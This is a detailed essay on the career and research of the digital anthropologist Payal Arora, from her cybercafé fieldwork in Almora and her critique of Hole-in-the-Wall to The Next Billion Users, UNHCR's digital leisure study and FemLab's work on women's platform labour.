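# Payal Arora: the career and work of a digital anthropologist

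## How did Payal Arora become a digital anthropologist?

Payal Arora is a digital anthropologist and Professor of Inclusive AI Cultures at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She studies how people in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East use computers, phones and artificial intelligence. She co-founded two research initiatives, FemLab and the Inclusive AI Lab. Her best-known books are *The Next Billion Users* (2019) and *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024).

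Digital anthropology is the study of how people use and understand digital technology in daily life. Its main method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time observing a community and talking with its members, then writes a detailed account. Arora told The Hindu that this research has practical value because a technology, however good, will fail if its makers do not know what moves people to adopt it. She has worked mostly in the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

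### From Bangalore to Columbia

The record of Arora's early years comes almost entirely from her own account. She grew up in Bangalore and as a teenager joined a Marxist artists' village, an experiment that lasted a year. In a Khaleej Times interview, *Bridging tech's deepest divides* (2025), she looked back on this as "my first ethnography". According to the informal biography on her website, she then waited tables, made street art and became an art dealer in San Francisco, and later "stumbled into research" in New York.

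Arora's CVs differ on her first degrees. Her 2026 CV lists a BA in English literature from Mount Carmel College, Bangalore, in 1994 and a BA in art from San Francisco State University in 1998. Her 2024 CV dates the Mount Carmel degree from 1996 to 1999 and omits San Francisco State. The two sets of dates can hardly both be right, because she would then have finished a degree in Bangalore a year after graduating in California. The 2026 version fits the San Francisco years better, but it is also self-reported.

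Both CVs date her Harvard master's to 2004, but the sources name the degree differently. The newer CV calls it a master's in international development policy, and the older one calls it a master's in international policy. The author's note to *Information Poverty = Rural Poverty?* (Arora, 2012) lists an "MEd", while *Review of my book "Dot Com Mantra"* (Barlow, 2011) lists an "M.A. in International Policy, Education". An education degree with a specialism in international policy would account for all four names.

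Arora had started doing research a little earlier. In the preface to *Dot Com Mantra* (2010), the book based on her doctoral work, she thanks Michael Spencer, founder of Hospital Audiences Inc. in New York, for her first research job, on a health project in 2002. She also credits Mark Warschauer, a scholar of education and technology, who pushed her to publish while she was at Harvard and whose book *Technology and Social Inclusion* set her direction.

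In 2004 Arora worked on Hewlett-Packard's "i-community" project in Kuppam, in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, where the company had set up computer kiosks for villagers. Over about half a year she saw mainly boys, often the same ones, come to play car games. Young people chose games and films over crop prices, soil tests and health information. Two decades later she told the Global Development Institute podcast that, before her academic career, funders had asked for proof that children were learning chemistry and mathematics at such kiosks. She said the children were playing, and admitted leaving out data that did not suit the story. She did not name the project, though Kuppam fits the description.

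Arora then did her doctorate, from 2005 to 2009, at Teachers College, Columbia University, in a programme on language, literacy and technology. Scholarships from the college and a Kellogg grant paid for it. Her supervisor was the anthropologist Hervé Varenne, whose distrust of popular explanations she describes as infectious. She chose to examine the popular claim that computers would lift the rural poor out of poverty.

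### Eight months in Almora

Almora lies in the Central Himalayas, in the north Indian state of Uttarakhand, about eight hours from Delhi. Its population was around 56,000, according to Arora's book. Nine in ten people in the surrounding district lived in villages and relied on subsistence farming. A great deal of public money had gone into computers since the state was created in 2000, and broadband had only recently arrived.

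She stayed eight months at Uttarakhand Seva Nidhi, a local charity for education and the environment, and spent about a third of her time travelling to nearby towns and villages. She interviewed teachers, traders, officials, students and holy men, keeping her tape recorder in plain view. Villagers talked to her readily because they trusted the charity. But its director was deeply sceptical of new technology as a development tool, and Arora concedes that her hosts' outlook may have influenced some discussions. This matters most for her unflattering findings on government computer schemes.

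Policymakers at the time treated rural poverty partly as a shortage of information. They reasoned that farmers who could look up crop prices online could bypass the middlemen who bought their produce cheaply. To test this idea, Arora lived and talked with about 160 farmers in all at three week-long meetings hosted by the charity. The farmers wanted to move from subsistence crops to crops that sold, and they already knew a good deal about kiwis, flowers and fish farming. One young man had learnt how to grow kiwis from traders in Delhi, the kind of people policymakers regarded as exploiters.

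A community organiser used peaches to explain the farmers' position. A farmer can keep picked fruit at home for only five or six days before it starts to rot, so he sends it at once to the market town of Haldwani. There a middleman negotiates for him, and the fruit goes overnight to Delhi in cold storage. The trader can report a false price. Payment may take months, and meanwhile the farmer borrows from the buyers at interest. Arora concludes that such a farmer lacks alternatives more than he lacks knowledge. Barlow, drawing on the book, adds that harvests were too small for farmers to profit even from perfect market information. But the organiser also said that the farmer could not find out the true price. Reliable prices would have made it harder for the trader to cheat him, but his fruit would still have rotted quickly and he would still have been in debt.

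The government's kiosks were in any case a poor source of prices. At a centre 45 minutes from Almora, Arora found six computers, two girls waiting for a class and a man reading his email. The official portal was three years overdue for an update. Users could print a form there but still had to take it to a government office. The young man who ran the centre stayed in business by teaching Microsoft software at 300 rupees a month.

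Private cybercafés had grown from four to about twenty in a year. Arora worked unpaid for a month in the one with the best reputation among students, an eight-by-ten-foot room with three computers, where customers stood over the staff and told them what to type. One biology student needed a project on animal behaviour. The assistant pasted Wikipedia's text on "elephant" into a document, and the owner told the assistant to keep only the first paragraph of each section and erase every sign of Wikipedia. The student, who never touched the keyboard, wanted animals that his classmates would not have, so they puzzled over a list that included the parma wallaby and settled for panda and squirrel.

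Arora set aside the question of whether this was cheating and asked what the student had needed to know: whom to ask, when to hold back and when to insist. Some teachers knew what was going on. An art-history teacher walked into the café and advised two girls to add Van Gogh's village to their search, and a school principal complained to Arora that the students had become "very good copycats". Arora admits she was complicit, since she typed for the students too.

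The café staff and the Delhi traders were intermediaries, people who stand between a user and a source of information. In Almora, intermediaries kept their roles after computers arrived and often gained new work as a result, although planners had expected computers to make such people unnecessary.

Schoolwork brought customers to the cafés mainly around exam time. For the rest of the year, the owners earned their living from leisure uses: Orkut (a social network then popular in India), online chat, dating sites, film songs and games. Arora surveyed students at three intercolleges, as the local secondary schools are known, and found that they had unequal access to computers but shared an interest in play and had similar career hopes. She objected to development agencies' assumption that poor people would put useful things first, arguing that nobody expects this of the rich. She later made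 this point central to her best-known book.

### The argument against technological determinism

Technological determinism is the belief that a technology has the same social effects wherever people introduce it. Optimistic determinists think computers let poor countries "leapfrog" illiteracy and poverty, while pessimistic ones think computers control people's minds and make cultures more alike. Arora rejects both versions and says she is biased towards the opposite view, that what people do with a technology depends on their circumstances.

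Her best evidence is a comparison within one small area. The government centres and the cafés had similar machines, but those in the centres stood nearly idle while those in the cafés drew crowds. The cafés had a central location, an owner who could repair faults and an assistant to ask for help. In his foreword to the book, Warschauer quotes the education scholar Chris Dede, who told the US Congress that information technologies are "more like clothes than like fire", meaning that people gain from them only by fitting them to their own lives. The difference between the cafés and the centres cannot be traced to any one cause, because the cafés also drew mostly townspeople while the centres aimed at villagers. Still, it is enough to counter strict determinism, because it shows that similar technology had different effects.

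Academic reviewers liked the book's argument better than its prose. Barlow praised the chapters on leisure and the account of girls who directed the café staff much as a mistress directs a servant, which Arora reads as a valid way of using a computer without touching it. But Barlow also called the book "extremely dense and steeped in academic jargon". In *Another review on my book "Dot Com Mantra"* (*The Australian Journal of Anthropology*), Gershon admired the critique of determinism but found the sentences too unwieldy for younger students.

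Gershon's more serious complaint was that Arora had confined her research to the café. This left open what happened to the copied projects at school, including whether teachers approved of them or thought some better than others. The principal's remark about copycats is only a partial answer, because it gives an opinion of copying but doesn't show how teachers marked the projects. Arora reposted both reviews on her own blog, so they may be a favourable selection.

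### Two Hole-in-the-Wall sites

Schools play a larger part in the case Arora pursued furthest, that of Hole-in-the-Wall, an Indian project that set computers into outdoor walls so that children could teach themselves. Arora (2010) investigated two of its failed sites in *Hope in the Wall?*. The project began in 1999, when the Indian IT company NIIT put a computer in the wall between its New Delhi office and a slum and placed a video camera in a nearby tree. By the project's account, children with little schooling learnt within eight months to open programs, surf the web and download games and music. Sugata Mitra, the physicist behind the experiment, called the method "minimally invasive education", in which groups of children learn with little or no intervention by a teacher. HiWEL, a joint venture between NIIT and the International Finance Corporation, then took the idea across India and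 abroad.

Arora found the remains of the two kiosks by chance. Both had opened in October 2002 on the grounds of government intercolleges. Vandals shut down the one in Almora within months, and only a cement structure with three gaping holes remained. The other, in a nearby village of about 600 people called Hawalbagh, lasted until 2007. HiWEL's staff in New Delhi did not know why it had stopped, and Arora offered to find out.

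A senior teacher in Almora told her that the organisers had given the keys to the school watchman and expected him to look after the computers without pay. "Now you tell me why should he take care of it?" the teacher asked. A colleague complained that the children had received no instruction and that bills kept coming for months after the machines had stopped working.

The caretaker in Hawalbagh, a man in his twenties, remembered four or five good years. Students came because the computers were free and their colleges had none. HiWEL had posted a full-time instructor there, whom the students occasionally consulted. Then nobody paid the electricity bill, and the authorities cut the power. The caretaker asked HiWEL to pay, heard nothing and locked the computers in a room. HiWEL's people told Arora they had expected the village head to take over after three years of support. Upkeep cost about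 300 rupees (eight US dollars) a month, the price of one person's computer lessons at the government centre.

Arora saw the unpaid bill as a symptom of a flaw in the project's design. HiWEL wanted children to learn away from teachers, yet it placed the kiosks on school grounds, where they seemed safer. Teachers had little reason to protect a project whose founder described teaching as invasive, and because they were indifferent, nobody was responsible for the kiosks. Involving them would have defeated the purpose, because they would have replaced the games with Excel charts and turned the kiosk into another classroom. Arora also doubts that children left to themselves share fairly. A few boys had taken over the Hewlett-Packard kiosks, and a conventional classroom, though rigid, may give more equal access.

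A former senior member of HiWEL, whom Arora interviews in *Dot Com Mantra*, had a simpler explanation. The method needed at least three children at a time and a place in public view. Almora failed for much the same reasons as two kiosks in Cambodia: hurried work in an unfamiliar place, bad sites, and older pupils who chased younger children away to send email or look at pornography. The interviewee called Almora "the worst failure we had" and said that most of the Indian kiosks had worked well. By this account, a better site might have saved the kiosk without any change to the idea of free learning.

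The evidence is inconclusive. Arora saw neither kiosk in use and had no surviving one nearby for comparison. Few people in Almora remembered theirs, the students in Hawalbagh mostly shrugged, and the fullest account came from a caretaker with a grievance against HiWEL. The article is also inconsistent. Arora first places the vandalism in Almora and the neglect in Hawalbagh, then later reverses them. She also dates her inquiry to two years after the project's start, which does not fit an opening in 2002 and a closure in 2007.

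The recollections support a narrower claim, that a kiosk needs somebody with the money and the motive to maintain it. They are not evidence that children cannot teach themselves, since the caretaker said that the students "did a lot on their own together". But he also mentioned an instructor, which is awkward for Mitra's theory because the kiosk that lasted was the one with an adult at hand.

The *British Journal of Educational Technology* invited the two researchers to answer each other. In *Afterthoughts* (Mitra and Arora, 2010), they agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Mitra accepted that indifferent institutions can make a kiosk fail and said that Almora was not an isolated case, since his 2006 book documents other vandalised sites. He pointed out that the damage had occurred in the richer town, not the poorer village. He rejected Arora's charge that the project had started a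 "romance" about children free of school, because its aim was to bring education to children in places that lacked good schools and could not attract good teachers. He also denied that HiWEL sought independence from schools, since it sold its products to them. That denial seems at odds with his admission, in the same reply, that involving teachers in the trials would have defeated the whole purpose.

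Arora in turn questioned Mitra's newer experiment in the village of Kalikuppam, where children with a kiosk and a volunteer mediator had achieved results that rivalled those of pupils at a high-performing private school. The village children had 75 days with the material, and she asked whether the private pupils had spent as long on it and what else they had learnt in that time. The village children had also continued to attend ordinary lessons, so their results could not be credited entirely to the kiosk. She asked how much teaching the mediator had done, and what would motivate a volunteer to continue for 75 days. Mitra was already studying whether local or online mediators could overcome the problems she had found in Almora and Hawalbagh.

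## What did Arora do at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and what did the books argue?

Arora joined Erasmus University Rotterdam in September 2009, the year she finished her doctorate, and stayed until the end of 2023. She began as an assistant professor in the Department of Media and Communication, became an associate professor in January 2015 and a full professor in September 2019, with a chair in Technology, Values and Global Media Cultures. According to her 2024 CV, which is the source of these exact dates, she was also academic director for user experience and inclusive design at the Erasmus Centre for Data Analytics from January 2020. Erasmus University Rotterdam confirms the associate professorship in a notice, and Utrecht University confirms both the Rotterdam chair and her move to Utrecht on 1 January 2024.

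With this chair, Arora moved from media studies to philosophy. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Payal Arora is appointed as Full Professor at ESPhil*, the chair was in the School of Philosophy and covered global ethics and digital cultures. The university wanted her to examine "AI for social good", the hope among aid agencies, foundations and governments that AI could expose corruption or replace human prejudice. It also wanted her to ask what counts as doing good, and whether bringing poor people online also draws them into an economy that profits from watching them.

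Her teaching won the university's Education Prize in 2017. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Payal Arora receives education prize*, the jury called her a "true storyteller" and praised her contribution to digital education. Students said she took them out of their comfort zone. The university also nominated her for the Dutch Teacher of the Year competition.

Towards the end of her Rotterdam years, she held a residency at Bellagio, the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Italy. Her CV dates it to 2022–2023, and the foundation's *Our Residents* lists her in the April 2023 group. The foundation says she worked on policy and design recommendations for reducing the harm algorithms do in the Global South.

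### Online spaces as parks

Arora's second book, *The Leisure Commons: A Spatial History of Web 2.0* (2014), is about leisure, which had kept Almora's cybercafés in business. "Web 2.0" was then the name for sites whose users supply the content, such as social networks. The book compares these sites with urban parks because enthusiasts had promised that both would be open, democratic and free for all.

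Arora uses different types of park to discuss disputes about the internet: protest parks for online activism, walled gardens for privacy and surveillance, and corporate parks for the unpaid work that users do for a platform. The comparison is meant to show that long before the internet, people argued over who owns, polices and profits from places of leisure. It should make readers warier of claims that social media are either wholly new or uniquely dangerous. But the analogy is limited, because a platform, unlike a park keeper, can record everything its visitors do and show each of them something different.

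Her CV describes the book as the winner of the "EUR Fellowship Award", but Erasmus Magazine's *Payal Arora* describes the EUR Fellowship as a research grant of €135,000 for up to two years. She received it in 2012, two years before the book came out. It was therefore not a book prize, though it may have paid for the research.

### The Next Billion Users

The "next billion users" are people, mostly in the Global South, who recently came online through cheap smartphones and data. The technology industry saw them as its next source of growth. Google set up a "Next Billion Users" lab in 2018, according to *The Next Billion Users*, National Taiwan University's announcement of a talk by Arora. She used the industry's phrase as the title of her best-known book, *The Next Billion Users: Digital Life Beyond the West* (Harvard University Press, 2019), but wanted readers to see these people not only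 as markets for the internet but also as publics who shape it.

Arora argues in the book that poor people go online for much the same reasons as everyone else, above all for digital leisure, which means play, friendship, romance and entertainment rather than work, study or public services. In a passage that The Book Review India quotes, she calls it "a centuries-old hypocrisy that leisure is the prerogative of the elites" while everyone else is expected to work.

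Researchers usually speak of two digital divides, one in access to the internet and one in the skill to use it. Arora adds a third, the "leisure divide", which her reviewers explain differently. Evan Malmgren, in The Nation's *The Race for Global Internet Access Is Not a Zero-Sum Game* (2019), describes it as inequality in people's ability to make the most of their free time, partly shaped by race and gender. Theodore Kinni, reviewing the book for the magazine strategy+business in 2019, says it is rooted in motivation and quotes Arora as saying it concerns what the global poor want from digital life. Malmgren's version fits the thesis better, because if rich and poor people want the same things, the gap between them must lie in money, privacy and freedom, and in whether funders regard poor people's fun as legitimate.

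Arora gathered her material in India, China, South Africa, Brazil and the Middle East. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Boston Globe covers Arora's upcoming book release with Harvard Press* lists factory towns, slums, townships and favelas (Brazil's poor urban settlements) among her fieldwork sites. She combined interviews and case studies with memories of development projects going back almost twenty years. In *Who are the next billion users and what do they want?*, Crichton (2019) calls the result a range of "argumentative vignettes".

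### Vans, a dating café and gaming factories

The book opens with Arora's first development project, in southern India, probably the Hewlett-Packard one in Kuppam. Besides the kiosks, the team sent vans with computers to remote villages to interest people in the internet, and showed free films to draw a crowd. The villagers came for the films and called the vehicles "movie vans".

Another case comes from the cybercafé in Almora where Arora had volunteered. She found teenagers there on dates, though she had expected them to be exploring the web. Boys and girls sat at separate computers, chatting with each other online and sometimes glancing across the room, while their friends waited outside as chaperones. Teenagers in the region also shared a single computer, passwords and profiles, which brought them closer. They saw sharing a password as a sign of trust, though a security adviser would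 tell them to stop.

In China, Arora looked at "gold farming", in which workers play online role-playing games for pay and collect virtual goods for sale to other players, many of them in the West. This complicates the idea of digital leisure, because the workers play as a job that supports other people's leisure in the same game.

She also defends a good deal of piracy. In places without cinemas, a CD or DVD can cost about a week's wages, so people copy films and music. Arora suggests that media companies should find ways to sell to people with little money before they tighten enforcement. Malmgren cites Malawi, which has no strong film industry of its own, so strict copyright there mainly protects foreign companies. The argument is harder to make for India, whose own film-makers lose sales to piracy.

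These cases are good evidence that people in very different places use the internet for fun, and they show how. They cannot show how much of people's time online goes on leisure, or how typical the people in them are. The range of countries is also a problem, because people outside the West are not necessarily poor. One of the book's cases is a YouTube fashion show organised by young women in Riyadh, but Saudi Arabia is a rich country and the organisers may not have been poor.

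### The case against aid agencies and technology firms

Arora's main complaint about aid agencies is that they fund internet access only when they can call it productive. If farmers use their phones to look at pornography instead of checking crop prices, an agency struggles to justify the next grant. "Is productivity a moral requirement of poverty?" she asks. She had felt this pressure herself, and once left children's games out of what she told funders.

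She is harshest on schemes that expect poor children to teach themselves. In the book, she returns to Hole-in-the-Wall and argues that its backers exaggerated the results, including by claiming that rural children had taught themselves molecular biology. She also criticises Nicholas Negroponte's One Laptop per Child, which gave cheap computers to children in poor countries. A poor child who learns nothing from an experiment may not have a good school to go back to, as a rich child does, and Arora likens the gamble to Russian roulette.

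Her criticism of companies begins with the "fortune at the bottom of the pyramid", the business scholar C. K. Prahalad's idea that firms could make money by selling to the world's poorest people and reduce poverty as they did so. Arora says few companies ever made that money. By Malmgren's account, she shows public-private partnerships and overhyped apps failing to solve local problems or, worse, taking over existing informal businesses. She also places today's data collection in a longer history that includes the British Empire's use of fingerprinting in India. Malmgren's own example is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people free access to a few websites. He regards it as a way to recruit customers under the guise of charity.

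### Reception

Reviewers broadly accepted the thesis. In D+C, a development magazine, Hans Dembowski agreed that young people in poor communities look for much the same things online as their peers in rich countries. He stressed the book's other finding, that those in poor communities go online under worse conditions. They tend to have less schooling and weaker English, spend a larger share of their income on their phones, and have less legal protection against exploitation.

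Narayanamoorthy (2019) also praised the book in a review of the same title, *The Next Billion Users*, but identified a gap. Arora says that men dominate digital leisure but discusses gender only briefly, and Narayanamoorthy suggests that the internet may work differently for women. This gap matters because, if the people Arora saw playing and flirting were mostly male, her claim about what "the poor" want may be partly a claim about what men are free to do. Arora turned to women's working lives a year later, when she co-founded FemLab.

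Malmgren thought casual readers might find the chapters on development projects dry. Kinni had a more substantial reservation, that Arora criticises the popular approaches without offering alternatives. She does propose cheaper legal media and evidence-based policy, but these proposals don't amount to a programme. Her next solo book, *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), deals with design directly.

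The book also appealed to readers with opposing aims. Malmgren hoped to see play freed from the profit motive, while Kinni recommended the book to executives who see the global poor as a key market. Arora acknowledged the worry about commercial use in her blog post *My Next Billion Users book wins the 2019 PROSE Award* (Arora, 2020). She replied that the book challenges companies' blanket approach to these users and gives companies a reason to offer more choice and safety, and to care about trust and pleasure as well as profit. She was also pleased that business had begun to treat these people as "legitimate consumers".

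The answer is only partly convincing, because a company that understands what people enjoy can use that knowledge to exploit them as easily as to serve them. Arora has both criticised companies and spoken at their events. Her page for the book includes a Dutch newspaper article from June 2019 calling on Facebook to be honest about its ambitions, an August talk at a KPMG event in Mumbai on ways to understand the "next billion user market", and a November talk at Spotify.

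Some of the book's advance praise came from Arora's professional contacts. Ronaldo Lemos directs the Rio de Janeiro institute where she was a fellow in 2015, and Shaun Wiggins runs Soteryx, a data company whose advisory board she sits on. The reviews by Malmgren, Kinni and Narayanamoorthy are better evidence of how outsiders received the book.

The book won a PROSE Award, the Association of American Publishers' prize for scholarly publishing. Arora's CV dates the award to 2019, but PROSE Awards' *2020 award winners* (2020) lists the book as the winner in Business, Management and Finance. The dates differ because the 2020 awards honoured books published in 2019.

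### Digital leisure in two Brazilian shelters

In 2021 Arora applied the thesis to displaced people in Brazil, in a project on their digital leisure. UNHCR, the UN Refugee Agency, funded the project with a grant of $50,000, according to her CV. Arora (2021), in *UNHCR grant on Digital leisure & Displaced populations in Brazil*, announced the grant alongside a passage from her book. The project produced two reports. UNHCR's *The digital leisure divide and forcibly displaced*, published in April 2022, reviewed existing research. Arora, Alencar and colleagues (2023) then reported the fieldwork in *The Digital Leisure Divide and the Forcibly Displaced*.

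The researchers worked in two shelters for Venezuelans in the northern city of Boa Vista between September and December 2021. They interviewed 15 people, held a focus group with seven and asked 11 to map which apps they used and what for. Twelve people took a week-long workshop with a professional videographer and made short films about their lives. All the participants were adults, and the charities that managed the shelters helped find them. UNHCR wanted to know whether leisure is a key reason displaced people take up digital technology, whether it has wider benefits, and whether the agency should plan for it.

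Most participants named music as their favourite digital pastime, partly because it uses little data or memory. Andrea, 42, spent 20 reais (about four dollars) on phone credit that lasted two or three days. To save credit, she went every day to the barbershop where her son-in-law worked and downloaded songs over the wifi. Ángel, a 20-year-old footballer, played the football game FIFA with his brother in Venezuela. Yuli, also 20, shared a tent with two other people, and they stepped outside to use the phone so that each could have time alone. People preferred WhatsApp and Facebook to apps made specially for refugees.

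Few people had a phone to themselves, and Arora and colleagues distinguish five ways of sharing one. At one end, co-owners have equal rights to the phone and settle any rules between them. At the other is "coercive lending", in which the owner controls and watches what the borrower does. A woman called Estela, whose own phone had been stolen, depended on her partner's, and he took it away even though she needed it for messages from the girls' school. Women in this position were mostly limited to practical uses. This is the study's best support for a leisure divide, and it adds some of the detail on gender that Narayanamoorthy had found lacking in the book.

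The evidence on what people wanted is mixed. When the researchers asked Yuli what she would do with unlimited data, she said she would look for an app that paid her to watch videos. Raquel, a 25-year-old kitchen assistant, preferred videos that taught her something, such as Portuguese or how to shape eyebrows, and after the workshop she began posting pictures of her beauty work. According to the report, many participants' hopes were about jobs, business and learning, although they also wanted plain entertainment.

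That result counts against a strong version of the thesis, especially because the interviews were designed around leisure. The report also defines leisure so broadly, including private messages and shopping, that it was almost bound to rank first. Rita, who was 20, made video calls to her son and her mother, and for a parent separated from a child such a call is hardly a pastime. UNHCR says that the fieldwork "validated" the earlier review, but a small group recruited through shelter staff can only illustrate it. Arora, whose thesis it was, was also one of the researchers.

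The report is also inconsistent about why leisure deserves support. John Warnes, the UNHCR innovation officer who worked on it, appeals to a right to leisure and rest. Elsewhere the report justifies leisure by its results, such as new skills, better mental health and possible income, and recommends it as a way to achieve development goals. Arora had objected in her book to this demand that poor people's pleasures be useful. An aid agency that must account for its budget may find the practical argument easier to act on.

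UNHCR has since drawn on the research in its work on games. In *Co-creating the future of refugee gaming*, Marcotte and Dimitrov cite it when describing a workshop where refugees advised the agency on running video game events for displaced people and built their own game controllers.

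## What is FemLab, and what has it found?

FemLab is a research initiative on the future of women's work, mainly in India and Bangladesh. Arora, then a professor in Rotterdam, founded it in 2020 with Usha Raman, a professor of communication at the University of Hyderabad. The name comes from the project's title, Feminist Approaches to Labour Collectives. Arora and Raman wanted to find out how women in insecure jobs use phones and social media to share grievances and organise, and whether better-designed technology would help them.

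Much of FemLab's research is about platform work, which is paid work found, assigned or managed through an app or website. For example, a beautician who gets her bookings from an app does platform work. FemLab also studies women such as street sweepers, who may not have a smartphone, though digital systems still affect their jobs.

### Funding and fieldwork

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public agency that funds research in poorer countries, paid for the project. IDRC's *Organizing digitally* puts the grant at 371,900 Canadian dollars over 30 months, while Arora's CV lists €250,000 for 2020 to 2022, roughly the same sum at the exchange rates of the time. The project was one of five that IDRC chose for a programme on women and the gig economy in South and Southeast Asia. Dowie, writing for the funder in *Preface*, explains that the proposal appealed because it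 also covered older kinds of women's work, such as garment-making, handicrafts and domestic service.

In *And so we begin, by organizing ourselves…*, Arora and Raman (2020) recount the team's first meeting, in Hyderabad on 27 January 2020. Within weeks the pandemic upset the team's plans. A year later, in *Second Progress Report*, Arora and Raman (2021) told IDRC that lockdowns had kept them away from the women they meant to study. They had spent the time on desk research, interviews with clothing brands and contacts with local charities, and hoped to start fieldwork in March 2021. In *The Tangled Web of Women in Work*, Raman, Arora and König (2023) date the project's interviews to between January 2020 and March 2022, so most of those with women workers probably took place in the second half of that period.

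In India, the researchers studied construction, sanitation, home-based craft work, salon services booked through an app, and ride-hailing. In Bangladesh, they focused on the garment industry. They also ran a blog with about 40 posts by team members and outside writers. One post is about Alaya Akter, who entered Bangladesh's garment trade in the early 1990s and lost her job at 48 when her factory automated. Another describes Nazia Fatima, 22, who waits for her brothers to leave for work before she goes to a tailoring course, and gets home before they do.

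It is unclear whether FemLab still runs projects in 2026. IDRC's page lists the grant as active, but its 30-month term ended long ago. The newest blog post, *Beyond Camp Politics* (Arora and Raman, 2023), dates from October 2023 and is about how universities handle arguments over Israel and Palestine. The latest event in FemLab's *Talks* took place in March 2024. Members have continued to publish together, and both founders co-wrote *Men in Beauty Work and Feminization of Digital Labor Platforms* (Komarraju, Pathak-Shelat and colleagues, 2025). In May 2025 the think tank LIRNEasia still introduced Arora as FemLab's co-founder.

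### Beauty workers and their ratings

Sai Amulya Komarraju, who joined FemLab as a doctoral student in Hyderabad, studied women who work through Urban Company, an Indian app for booking home visits from beauticians, cleaners and repairers. Komarraju, Arora and Raman had already written about such workers in *Agency and servitude in platform labour* (2021), which noted that customers often treat a beautician in their home as a servant. In *Whisper Networks and Workarounds* (2023), Komarraju returns to this point and asks how the women defend themselves. The study is based on interviews with beauty workers in Hyderabad. Komarraju quotes four of them under changed names but does not say how many were interviewed.

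A worker has to accept a booking before she learns who the customer is. The customer rates her after the job. If her ratings fall, she has to retrain, which takes time she could have spent earning, and the company may block her account. She therefore answers to two supervisors, the company and the customer. Archana, who helped lead a protest outside the company's Hyderabad office in 2020, said that workers put up with any behaviour "just for the sake of ratings".

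The women described customers who picked fights to avoid paying, or who booked several treatments and then cancelled the expensive ones. Some customers let them fill and drain a pedicure machine in the bathroom but would not let them use the toilet. During the pandemic, the company also told workers to disinfect everything they had touched, including the doorbell, and asked customers to rate their hygiene. Komarraju connects the toilet refusals and the disinfecting with caste and the old belief that some people's touch pollutes, though none of the workers quoted mentions caste. The connection is more convincing for the toilets than for the disinfecting, because businesses of all kinds were cleaning surfaces at the time.

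The company stepped in if a worker complained before she began a treatment. Once she had started, the customer controlled her rating, and if they had a dispute, the company gave the customer a discount. It rarely acted on a complaint from only one woman. When several women complained about the same customer, or repeatedly refused that customer's bookings, it asked them for details and sometimes blocked the customer.

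This gave the workers a reason to share information. Women who had trained together or worked in the same area formed WhatsApp groups, where they swapped jokes, quarrelled, discussed new company rules and named difficult customers. Komarraju calls these groups "whisper networks", a term usually used for women's private warnings about men who harass, though many of the customers here were middle-class women. A worker who recognised a name from the group would often cancel and pay the penalty, because she expected a bad rating, which could cost her more.

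Komarraju compares the groups with a practice that predates the apps. In 2018 domestic workers in Hyderabad told her that men had stalked some of them at bus stops, so they had arranged for six drivers to take them to work in auto-rickshaws, eight or nine women to a vehicle. On the way they settled the going rate for each neighbourhood, agreed not to take each other's jobs and decided that three days' paid leave a month was reasonable. Older women warned newcomers about abusive households. The rides and the chat groups both became ways of organising, though neither began as one. Arora had made a similar point about cybercafés, arguing that a researcher who looks only for useful activity will miss much of what people do with a technology.

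The study shows how a whisper network operates, but not how common such networks are. Archana, a protest leader, is its most quoted source, and she may be better connected than most of her colleagues. Komarraju doesn't quote any customers or managers.

The chapter also covers workers' hardships more than their gains. *Watched, but Moving*, a separate study of platform beauty workers, helps fill this gap through interviews with 19 women in Bangalore. App work had loosened some of the social controls on where these women could go and whether they could take a job, and some of the women drew a sense of agency from the visibility that came with being monitored. But the work did not fundamentally change the social rules they lived under.

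### *Feminist Futures of Work*

Komarraju's study is a chapter in FemLab's main publication, *Feminist Futures of Work*, which Arora, Raman and the sociologist René König edited for Amsterdam University Press in 2023. The book is free to read and has 23 chapters in four parts, on design, governance, networks and vision. The contributors include academics, activists, consultants, an investor and employees of technology companies.

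Raman and colleagues start from the paradox that women in emerging economies such as India have become better educated while their share of the workforce has fallen. A common explanation is that as families grow richer, conservative ones keep women at home. Raman and colleagues accept that this plays a part, but they also cite research that attributes the decline to a lack of jobs women would want to take and keep. They add that official figures leave out much of women's work, especially on farms and in crafts, where it is counted only as part of the household's income.

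The editors also dispute that gig work is new. Women in construction and sanitation have long hired themselves out by the hour, and craft workers by the task, without secure contracts or clear obligations on the employer. Apps change how these workers find customers and answer to them, but the work was already insecure. Reforms aimed only at apps would therefore miss most of these women. The editors want any reform to begin with workers at the bottom of the supply chain, and expect it to help others too, since automation can also make jobs in rich countries less skilled and less secure.

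Arora's own chapter argues against tying work to honour, and for treating all labour as dignified. She had written about this on the FemLab blog, where she recalled three and a half years as a waitress in an Indian restaurant in San Francisco. She also co-wrote a chapter on digital leisure and work among displaced people in Latin America.

The editors are proud of the book's variety, but it makes the evidence uneven. Some chapters report fieldwork, and others are personal reflections. Some authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. The Ola Mobility Institute, the research arm of a ride-hailing company, argues in its chapter that well-designed platforms can narrow the gap between men and women. An author from Meesho, an online marketplace, describes women sellers gaining confidence there. Both claims may be true, but they need more independent support than Komarraju's criticisms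 of a company she did not work for.

### From feminist design to FemWork

Feminist design means designing technology around the needs of women and other people who have little power over it, including their ability to organise. In *A feminist design manifesto for the future of work* (2021), Arora and Raman ask who decides how women workers appear online and how their communities form. At Urban Company, software engineers decide much of this. One engineer says in FemLab's *Centered but invisible* (2021) that the job was to "automate the entire process".

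Arora and Raman later developed their approach under the name FemWork, which they chose to contrast with "FemTech", the industry that sells apps and devices for women's health. In *Conclusion*, Arora, Raman and König (2023) object that FemTech treats social problems as things a woman can fix by buying a product. It also collects intimate data, which may reach a woman's employer through a workplace wellness scheme and be used against her. They replace "tech" with "work" to draw attention to the labour behind every device, from mining the minerals in a phone to the gig work that keeps an app running.

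They name four routes to FemWork, and explain the first in more detail than the others:

- **Inclusive design** starts from the people whom designers usually overlook. Asking workers to help design a system is useful but adds to the load of people who are already overworked, so designers should also follow established standards for fair work. They should remember that the user may be a whole family, since relatives often control a woman's phone.
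- **Care-based networks** put mutual support ahead of individual self-help. Cooperatives and workers' groups count as innovators here, as much as the founders of technology companies do.
- **Collective governance** combines common standards across platforms with real power for local and regional bodies, and gives civic groups the independence to hold those bodies to account.
- **Empathetic vision** extends to producers the concern that companies usually reserve for customers. When the pandemic disrupted supply chains, the editors observe, businesses worried about late deliveries more than about unpaid garment workers.

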